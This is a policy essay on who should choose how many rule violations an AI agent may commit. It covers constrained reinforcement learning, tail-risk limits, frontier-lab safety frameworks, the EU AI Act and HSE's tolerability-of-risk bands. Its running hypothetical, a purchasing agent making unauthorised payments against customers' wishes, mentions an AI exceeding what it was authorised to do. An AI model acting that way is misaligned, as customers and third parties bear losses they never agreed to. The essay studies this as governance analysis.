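# Who decides how many violations an AI system is allowed

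## What a violation budget is and why someone has to choose it

A violation budget is the number, rate or probability of rule violations that a design or regulation allows in an AI system. A violation is an action by the system that breaks a rule someone has set for it, such as making a payment without authorisation. Violation budgets matter mostly for AI agents, which take actions with tools or in the world rather than only producing text, so their mistakes can move money or delete records before anyone has checked them. An agent that never breaks a rule often does very little. So although everyone would like zero violations, many engineers make the agent as useful as they can while keeping violations under a fixed level, which someone has to choose.

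Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that handles 1,000,000 tasks a year, reordering stock, booking travel and renewing subscriptions for its customers. In 1 task out of 10,000, the agent makes a payment the customer did not authorise. That comes to 100 unauthorised payments a year, with an average harm of £500 each, or £50,000 in all. These figures are hypothetical, but agents that can make payments are already in use, and Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, warns that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". The company's engineers can estimate what it would take to reduce the number to 50 a year, but they cannot determine through engineering alone whether 100 is too many or 50 is few enough.

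### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical form of the idea is the constrained Markov decision process, for which researchers usually cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its unconstrained part describes an agent moving through situations, or states. In a state s the agent takes an action a. The world then passes to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the step earns a reward r, a number standing for how useful it was. A policy, π, is the agent's way of choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, beginning in a state drawn at random from a distribution ρ₀ and lasting at most H steps. The constrained version adds a cost c for every step, zero or positive, and a limit d on how much cost may build up. In the notation of Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the problem is then:

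maximise E[R] over all policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and C is the sum of the costs. E is the expected value, the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a simple cost of 1 for each step that violates a safety requirement and 0 for any other step, so C counts violations. The limit d that the purchasing agent's present conduct just meets depends on what counts as an episode. It is 100 if an episode is a whole year of the agent's work, and 0.0001 if an episode is a single task.

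A solver looks for π and takes everything else in the problem, including d, as given. Berducci and Grosu call d "a user-provided safety threshold", and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the same form to training a language model, uses almost the same phrase. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collect seven common ways of writing the constraint, all of which take a threshold as given.

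For each value of d, a solver can compute the most reward that any policy can earn within that limit. Tightening d never raises this maximum and usually lowers it. The reward lost per unit of tightening, known as the shadow price of the limit, can vary with d. These calculations don't determine which d is correct, so somebody has to choose by weighing usefulness against harm, and the two often fall to different people. No setting is neutral, because a developer who leaves the constraint out accepts any number of violations, and one who sets d = 0 accepts whatever loss of usefulness follows. Tetteh and Fleming set d at 25 for every task they test, from steering round hazards to running under a speed limit. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what harm is acceptable.

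Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reach the same conclusion by considering certification. They want an authority to set an acceptable failure probability, δ, before anyone tests an AI system against it, and they argue that engineering alone cannot determine δ. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit. A society that sets a limit of 70 miles an hour accepts, usually without saying so, that some drivers who obey it will still have accidents, in exchange for being able to travel.

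### Average, chance and worst case

The limit E[C] ≤ d applies to the average cost, so a system can meet it and still occasionally do something terrible. Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have no cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well below a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

A different kind of limit, which engineers call a chance constraint, requires the probability of at least one violation during an episode to stay below some δ. In the example that probability is 10 per cent, so the system would fail a chance limit of 5 per cent while passing the limit on the mean. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that roboticists often think in these terms, asking that a drone's probability of hitting an obstacle in one flight stay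 under a set figure, and that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, and Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a strict enough limit on the average also limits the chance. A chance limit does not guarantee a low average, however. An agent that goes wrong in only 1 per cent of episodes, but commits 5,000 violations each time, passes a 5 per cent chance limit while averaging 50 violations per episode.

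The remaining option is to limit the worst cases directly. Tetteh and Fleming limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, which in their study is the worst tenth. The CVaR of the 100 episodes above is 100, so a CVaR limit of 25 would rule them out, although the limit on the mean allowed them. The strictest version requires every episode to stay within the limit with probability one.

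One year, the purchasing agent might make 100 unauthorised payments that each do £500 of harm, or £50,000 in total. Another year, it might make 99 that each do £100 of harm and one that does £40,100, which might be a small firm's payroll for the month. The number of violations, the total harm and the average harm are the same in both years, so a budget that limits only those quantities would allow both or neither. A limit on the chance of any violation during the year wouldn't separate them either, because with a million tasks some violation is practically certain in both. To separate them, the budget has to limit the harm from the worst payments.

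So far, the evidence on whether trained systems behave this way comes mainly from simulated robots. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and ran each policy for 100 episodes. Across the policies, the average for the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so they show plain failure more than a loophole. One algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, did show the loophole clearly on the simplest task. Its policy averaged 19 across all episodes, under the limit of 25, but 139 in the worst tenth. The policy was also nearly useless, earning a reward of 2.9, while three algorithms that exceeded the limit earned rewards of about 25.

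Even a perfectly trained agent can far exceed its limit in some episodes if the limit applies to expected damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which the agent can either do one unit of damage for one unit of reward and carry on, or stop. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the optimal policy carries on with probability c/(1 + c) each time. With a limit of five units, it does more than ten units of damage in about 13 per cent of episodes. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument in general form for agents built on language models. If a disaster has a small probability ε and everything else does almost no harm, the expected harm is about ε times the harm of the disaster, which can look negligible however bad the disaster is.

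Stricter kinds of limit have drawbacks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that chance and tail limits depend on credible probability estimates, which are hardest to get for rare events. These limits can also make a system much less useful. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on navigation among dense hazards, reward collapsed before the tail came anywhere near the budget, though on simulated running tasks they could control the tail and keep the reward. The choice of which kind of limit to use therefore has its own consequences, and someone makes it before any number is discussed.

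### The other choices inside the number

Setting a budget of "one hundred violations a year" involves at least four decisions, and different people in a company may well make them.

Someone first has to decide what counts as a violation. For example, a customer tells an AI agent to buy printer paper for under £40, and it buys paper for £38 from a shop that adds a £9 monthly membership. The records may not settle whether the customer authorised the £9. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports on bankers discussing how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a similar gap in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records what each party to a disputed purchase was shown but is little help to users whose agents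 bought something they never approved.

In training, another piece of software usually determines what counts as a violation. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images, with one budget for giving harmful help and another for refusing harmless requests. A scoring model evaluates each answer, and the budgets apply to the rates it measures, so violations it misses don't count. If the purchasing company's detector overlooked one unauthorised payment in three, the dashboard would show about 67 in a year with 100. Because it is hard to specify constraints correctly and completely, *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) tries to infer them from the behaviour of experts instead of having people write them. The demonstrations provide a cost function, but the budget remains a separate parameter.

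Someone also has to decide how much each violation counts. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formula for an agent's policy violation rate, averaged over runs, that covers violations such as unsafe tool actions, leaks of private data and disallowed content. Unless somebody assigns different weights, a leaked medical file and a forbidden joke add the same amount to the total. Even violations of the same type may need different weights. Taking £500 from a pensioner is likely to do more harm than taking £500 from an airline, though the company's ledger records the same amount for both. Violations don't have to be added into a single total, either. *Safety as a Budget* keeps its two budgets separate, so that a model cannot make up for harmful answers by refusing less.

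Someone also has to choose which deployments a budget covers and over what period. If the purchasing agent's business grows tenfold and its error rate stays the same, it still meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the number of unauthorised payments rises from 100 to 1,000. A customer who gives the agent 50 tasks a year has about a 1 in 200 chance of at least one unauthorised payment that year, assuming that errors are independent, and may care only about that figure. Scope also matters within a single job. Pan and colleagues give all the steps of an agent's workflow one shared budget, so a risky early step leaves less for the later ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, worries that a policy can keep to its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions, and so limits each action to the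 remaining budget divided by the number of steps left.

The number is the last of the four choices. It attracts most of the argument and is the easiest to get round. A company limited to 100 violations a year can comply by improving its agent, but also by deciding that payments under £50 do not count, or by splitting one product into three and claiming a budget for each. Whoever controls the definition, the weights and the scope therefore has much of the control over the number too, so a proposal about who should set the budget is incomplete unless it covers all four.

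### Why process safety is the natural comparison

Other industries have long faced this problem. Process safety is the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous substances. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment* traces the modern rules to a British expert committee on major hazards and to the accident at Seveso in Italy, which prompted European legislation. In Britain the main rules are now the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. According to *Introduction to Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH)*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), they apply mainly to the chemical industry, but also to some storage, explosives and nuclear sites. HSE and the environment agencies enforce the rules together, with a separate nuclear regulator replacing HSE at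 nuclear sites. The central duty on a business is to "take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents involving dangerous substances". This duty sets no number, so somebody still has to decide which measures are necessary.

A chemical plant resembles the purchasing agent in ways that make a budget hard to set. The activity is useful, and the only sure way to eliminate its risk is to stop it. The operator controls the hazard and knows far more about it than anyone outside, while some of the harm falls on neighbours who get none of the profit. Small leaks are common and disasters rare, so one average cannot describe both. Over several decades, regulators have developed two broad approaches: numerical limits on the risk that people must tolerate, and a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) already proposes the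 second for judging complex models in safety-critical industries. The comparison with the purchasing agent is far from exact, because a bank can refund most unauthorised payments, whereas deaths are irreversible.

### What would make the choice legitimate

Suppose the company chooses 100 violations a year by itself, and independent experts later agree that this was the best possible figure. A customer who lost £500 could still object that the company had no right to decide it. The objection is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds others, and not about whether the decision was good. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on the ethics of digital health, illustrates the distinction with a criminal trial. People can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate even if they believe the verdict was wrong.

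The most developed account of what legitimacy requires comes from health care, where officials have to deny some patients treatment for the sake of others. Norman Daniels and James Sabin call their approach "accountability for reasonableness". As *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (Hutton Ferris and Kniess, 2026) explains, decision-makers must publish their reasons, fair-minded people must be able to recognise those reasons as relevant, there must be a way to challenge the decision, and some form of regulation must ensure that all of this happens. Adapted to violation budgets, and with two additions, this approach gives five criteria.

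Daniels and Sabin's conditions concern how a body decides, but people also dispute which body should set a violation budget, so the first condition to add is authority. The decision-maker needs a mandate, either from law or from the agreement of the people it binds. A contract might give the purchasing company a mandate over its own customers' money, but it cannot give the company one over a shop that has to take back the goods. Next, the decision-maker must give public reasons, publishing the budget along with grounds that the people who may lose by it can recognise as relevant.

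The other addition is a hearing for the people exposed to the risk, held before the decision and not only on appeal. It is the most contestable of the five. Hutton Ferris and Kniess stress that in Daniels and Sabin's framework public participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy, and they doubt that assemblies of randomly chosen citizens generally improve decisions. But a hearing can be as simple as a consultation, and people who bear a risk without sharing in the benefit have the strongest claim to one. AI companies do not reliably provide such hearings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' published safety policies, gives one developer zero for its process of defining risk tolerance because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what risk it would accept.

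Accountability means that an identifiable person or body answers for the budget if an agent exceeds it or if the figure turns out to have been a reckless choice. Revision means that the figure can change as evidence comes in and the agent's uses change. Levy and Perl include both in their proposal, which puts δ and its justification on a formal record that regulators can audit and affected people can contest.

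*Who decides who goes first?*, an article on the allocation of health care, suggests settling such criteria for a fair and legitimate decision first, and then choosing the decision-maker by its ability to meet them. For AI agents there are five main proposals. Some hold that the firms that build a model (developers) and the firms that put it to work (deployers) should set the budget, since they know the system best and can adjust it fastest. Others want a safety regulator to publish numerical limits that bind every firm. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") view replaces a fixed allowance with a duty on firms to keep reducing violations until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. A fourth view is that only elected representatives may decide what risk people must tolerate, because that decision is an act of government. Finally, some people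 reject any budget for certain violations, on the ground that no amount of benefit to others entitles anyone to plan for them.

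## The case for letting developers and deployers set the budget

Developers and deployers already set most of the violation budgets that exist, because few laws specify a number. There is a good case for letting them continue.

One argument for letting developers and deployers set the budget is that they know more about the violations than outsiders do. Suppose that 70 of the purchasing agent's 100 unauthorised payments come from free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. The company can see this in its logs, while an outsider sees only the total. The company can also estimate that having the agent ask customers to confirm every recurring charge would prevent most of the 70 payments, but that some customers would ignore the question and run out of printer paper. The developer of the underlying model knows how it fails across thousands of deployments and how much less useful a tighter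 limit in training would make it. So it may be best for the developer to set outer limits and for each deployer to choose a stricter one where it needs to, since a hospital ordering medicines can tolerate fewer errors than an office ordering pens.

Companies can also change a limit quickly. This matters because an agent's error rate can change overnight if the developer updates the model or the deployer connects a new tool. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models, is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and when *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined the Act's standard for acceptable risk two years later, the EU institutions were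 still negotiating the wording.

Finally, the company loses money when its agent goes wrong. It has to refund customers, some of them leave, and a few may sue, so it has its own reasons to keep violations down.

A limit on violations is easier to discuss than a penalty, which a developer could instead subtract from the agent's reward for each violation, leaving training to find the balance. Hardly anyone outside the engineering team could tell whether a penalty of 0.3 units of reward per unauthorised payment is too low, whereas customers, managers and journalists can all argue about a limit of 100 such payments a year. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) makes a similar point about robots, arguing that costs and budgets are easier to tune than a reward because engineers can give them a clear physical meaning.

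A fixed penalty also doesn't determine the number of violations. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained simulated robots on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. An algorithm that subtracted costs from the reward at a fixed rate stayed within the limit on seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. Another algorithm, which adjusted the penalty during training to meet the limit, stayed within it on seven, eight and eight tasks, but earned low rewards. Someone who cares about the number of violations therefore does better to specify that number and let the software work out the penalty.

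### How researchers choose the limit

Researchers who train agents under a violation limit tend to copy the limit from earlier work or fit it to what their algorithms can do. A limit of 25 dates back at least to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Tetteh and Fleming still used it in 2026, and Tomilin and colleagues use it as their default. The limit makes no difference at the easiest level of two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, because even an algorithm that ignores violations stays below 25.

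Tomilin and colleagues let users change the limit, partly because a nuclear reactor tolerates less error than a self-driving car and partly because the limit controls how hard a task is. They trained one algorithm with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it, so the shadow price (the reward lost per unit of tightening) rose as the limit fell. A developer can plot this relationship for its own system to help choose a budget.

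Other researchers give each task its own limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, allow a cost of 5 on three running tasks and 20, 35 and 40 on three navigation tasks of increasing difficulty. They explain that a single loose limit would mean nothing on simple tasks, while a single tight one would make complex tasks infeasible. To check, they repeated the experiment with a limit of 20 on every task. These are the average returns (total reward per episode) for PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that they trained on the true costs:

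| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Return at limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal (navigation) | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push (navigation) | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button (navigation) | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

The return fell by 62 per cent on Push and 71 per cent on Button. The other three algorithms also did worse on both tasks, and the differences between them mostly disappeared, so the uniform limit was no use for comparing them. On the running tasks, where the uniform limit of 20 was four times the usual one, the robots used almost all of the extra allowance, but their return rose by at most 7 per cent.

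Outside a benchmark, task difficulty would be a strange basis for deciding how much harm to allow. The robot on the Button task is allowed to hit obstacles twice as often as the one on the Goal task because current algorithms do badly at Button with a lower limit, even though a collision counts the same in both. If companies set budgets this way, the agents that performed worst would get the highest limits. A company might argue that the harder job is more valuable, but it would then have to show that the value justifies the extra harm, which nobody needs to do for a benchmark.

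For language models, the limit can be hidden in the training data. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a chatbot on separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmless its answers are. People also label answers as safe or unsafe, and a cost model learns to score the safe ones below zero and the unsafe ones above it. The limit is then zero, and the people who label the answers, and whoever writes their instructions, determine what it permits by deciding what counts as safe.

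Li and colleagues adapted Safe RLHF to their simulated robots and generated the labels from the true costs, so they could compare the learned limit with the real one. On the Button task, the robot's average learned cost was just below zero, which suggested that it complied. Its true cost averaged about 51, against a limit of 40. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the cost model, which learned a roughly symmetrical spread of costs and so underestimated the rare episodes in which one collision leads to many more. A developer could choose a limit in good faith, train a system to meet it, and unknowingly deploy one that exceeds it by about a quarter.

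### What company safety frameworks limit

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that explain when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protection. These frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks, not unauthorised payments, but they are the fullest public account of how developers decide what risk is acceptable. They rarely give a probability of harm.

Most of them use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely, so a model that has it needs stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists such thresholds among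 the features that twelve companies' policies share.

The frameworks differ more in how they describe the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a more serious critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

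*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic narrowed its commitments. The first version of the policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. The company dropped this approach in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards and on whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

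One reason for avoiding probabilities is that there is little data from which to estimate them. The purchasing company can count its unauthorised payments, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. A developer can at least test what a model can do before releasing it, though even that is getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

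Another reason is that the total risk depends on what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This leads to arguments about marginal risk, the risk that one company's systems add to what others already impose. Such an argument can be correct and still leave everyone badly off. Suppose ten companies run similar purchasing agents, and fraudsters trick the agents into 1,000 payments a year. If one company withdrew, its customers and the fraudsters would mostly move to the other nine, and the total might fall by only 20. Each company could truthfully say that it adds just 20 payments, while the total remained 1,000. Anthropic has partly allowed for this. When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit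 Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, must also approve it, and the company must acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

Capability thresholds therefore differ from a violation budget, because they determine when a company adds protection but not how much harm it may accept afterwards. Under established risk management frameworks, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it starts measuring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that emerging practice among AI developers often departs from these frameworks and may undermine them.

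xAI came closest to publishing a violation budget. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared eight developers' policies in November 2025 and found that xAI had set two numerical limits. Under these, its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone can understand these limits and object to them, which is an advantage over a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But the institute found that xAI had not tied either number to a particular threat or safeguard.

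Neither reason for avoiding probabilities applies well to everyday violations, which are common enough to count and can be reduced by a deployer without waiting for its rivals. For these violations, developers have put more effort into defining good conduct than into limiting how often a model departs from it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Its models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. The agent whose purchase of printer paper came with a £9 monthly membership arguably followed its literal instruction, but it probably went against what the customer wanted, so it did something wrong under the new approach.

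That standard is better for the customer, but it makes violations harder to count because someone has to judge what the customer meant each time. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. With one update, OpenAI changed what counts as misbehaviour in models that many other businesses build on, so it has already made part of the decision for those businesses, however many violations they choose to allow.

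### What European law leaves to the provider

The EU has the most developed law on acceptable risk from AI, but it mostly lets companies decide what is acceptable, provided they decide carefully. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to manage its risks until the residual risks are acceptable. High-risk systems include many that affect people's access to jobs, education or essential services. An agent that buys office supplies would probably not qualify.

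The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that nobody could comply with this standard, because there is always one more safeguard to add and the proposal gave no principled reason for stopping. They cite the history of medical device regulation. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost when deciding whether a risk was low enough, and a later edition ruled out economic considerations in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Manufacturers still traded safety against cost, but out of sight, and some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

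Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred amendments the European Parliament proposed in 2023. These would require a provider to show that residual risk was "reasonably judged" to be acceptable, and would let it weigh safety measures against the system's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take their account of reasonableness from negligence law, which considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. But they do not want to leave this judgement to companies alone. They think it needs detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and a say for the people it affects.

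The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It omits Parliament's word "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable", and Article 9 does not tell providers to weigh safety measures against benefits. The suggestion that providers involve experts and outside stakeholders remains only in the preamble, which is not binding. Much of the original criticism still applies, because "technically feasible" gives no more guidance about cost than "as far as possible" did.

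Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose and that they have defined in advance. This is close to legally requiring a violation budget, but the Act lets the provider decide the size of the budget, subject to any technical standards. Under the proposal that Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined, most providers would also certify their own compliance. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

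Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had separate duties since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers of the most capable models can meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code set measurable thresholds for each large-scale risk, justify them and add a safety margin for uncertainty. The code allows thresholds based on what a model can do, so companies can largely keep their existing approach. The institute found that most thresholds were still qualitative in late 2025, and that Anthropic had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for one category of weapons. Companies still choose their own limits under the code, but they must explain their choices, which helps make their reasons public and hold them accountable.

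### The incentive to choose a loose limit

The main objection to letting a company choose its own limit is that it profits from a loose one. Halving the purchasing agent's 100 unauthorised payments would prevent £25,000 of harm a year. Suppose it would also cost the company £15,000 in lost business. Society would be £10,000 better off with the tighter limit. But if customers notice and reclaim only two-fifths of the money, the company would save £10,000 in refunds and lose £15,000 in business, so it keeps the limit at 100. Its engineers may have perfect information about the agent and still recommend the wrong number, because the company counts only the harm it has to pay for.

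A company can also relax a limit when it becomes inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and gave a sensible reason for the extension, that rushing makes tests worse. But it made the decision to double the deadline it had missed, which would usually be up to someone else. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

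Defenders of company-set budgets can answer that liability corrects the incentive. If the company had to pay for all the harm its agent caused, it would spend £15,000 to save £25,000 and would choose the tighter limit without being told to. In principle this protects strangers as well as customers, since a court can order compensation for someone who had no contract with the company. The company's choice is also provisional, because a judge may later decide that its precautions were inadequate.

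In practice, liability covers much less than the full harm. Few people would go to court over £500. The shop that has to take back unwanted goods has a weaker claim than the customer, because English negligence law does not generally compensate third parties for purely financial losses. And a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of being sued is a weaker deterrent against the catastrophes that the safety frameworks address.

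Insurance could help with some of this. An insurer that expected to pay for unauthorised payments would want evidence of how often an agent makes them, and would charge more if they were frequent. An outsider with money at stake would then be checking the company's estimate. Insurance would also make compensation more likely when the company could not afford it. But an insurer covers only what the company might legally owe. If the law gives the shop no claim, the shop's losses don't affect the premium, and neither the company nor the insurer has a reason to reduce them. Insurance would also weaken the company's incentive to be careful if the premium ignored the agent's record.

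If the company publishes its limit, anyone can read it and cite it in a complaint, but publication gives them no power to change it. A shop could see that the company tolerates 100 unauthorised payments a year and refuse to deal with its agent, if it could recognise the agent. Outside reviewers can make publication more useful. Anthropic has committed to at least one external review whenever it heavily redacts a report on a model able to automate AI research, and the reviewers will publish their own findings.

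Customer choice does the least for third parties. A shop, or a person whose stolen card details an agent uses, cannot switch to a safer provider because they never chose a provider. Customer choice may not do much for customers either. If someone gives the agent 50 tasks a year, switching to a competitor whose agent is twice as safe would cut their yearly chance of an unauthorised payment from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, and they could use both agents for decades without noticing a difference. A business that runs 100,000 tasks a year would notice, because it would see about ten unauthorised payments a year from one agent and five from the other. Competition therefore works best for large buyers, who also have the bargaining power to negotiate a limit in their contracts.

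The argument from knowledge is stronger than the argument from incentives, but it doesn't show that the company itself should set the limit. A company's logs and test results show how many violations happen, why they happen and what it would take to prevent them, but the company could give that evidence to someone else, who could then choose the limit. Anthropic accepts something close to this for catastrophic risks. It writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

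## The case for numerical limits set by a safety regulator

A safety regulator can ask for a company's logs and test results, but it doesn't share the company's interest in a loose limit because it loses no customers by tightening one. It can also apply the same limit to every company. When fraudsters were tricking ten companies' purchasing agents, no company could lower the total much by withdrawing. A regulator could tighten the limit for all ten on the same day, and none of them would lose business to a laxer rival. A published limit also gives customers and shops a standard that the company did not write for itself.

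The regulator still needs a basis for the number it sets. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has explained in unusual detail how it chose its figures for the risk of death, so readers can check whether its reasons are good and whether they would apply to AI agents.

### From Sizewell B to every workplace

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. He found that the public had too little information to understand how Britain regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that HSE publish "guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power stations, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which a government spokesman, quoted in Hansard (1988), the record of debates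 in Parliament, called "a contribution to public discussion". Until then, according to HSE, people had tended to leave the extent of industrial risks to experts, some of whom thought that open discussion would only provoke objections.

HSE revised the document in 1992, after public comments and a second inquiry, in which Michael Barnes examined a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach from nuclear power to all hazards covered by workplace safety law.

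The framework sorts risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and HSE would rule out the activity unless somebody can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable, meaning so small that HSE would not usually ask for more. In between are tolerable risks, which people live with for the sake of a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling them and will reduce them further where that is reasonably practicable. HSE stresses that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because some of the people exposed might never have agreed to the risk. These are the boundaries for one person's probability of being killed in a year:

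| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE has a separate criterion for societal risk, the risk of many deaths at once. For a single major industrial site, it treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE offers figures only for deaths and describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

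### The reasons for the figures

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks of jobs people already did. In its 1992 revision, it estimated that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Coalface miners, roofers and offshore oil workers were near that level, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE thought it clear that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, and noted that 1 in 10,000 was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary of 1 in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not lead people to change how they live. In 2001 HSE added that a person's yearly risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime, so an extra 1 in a million is tiny by comparison.

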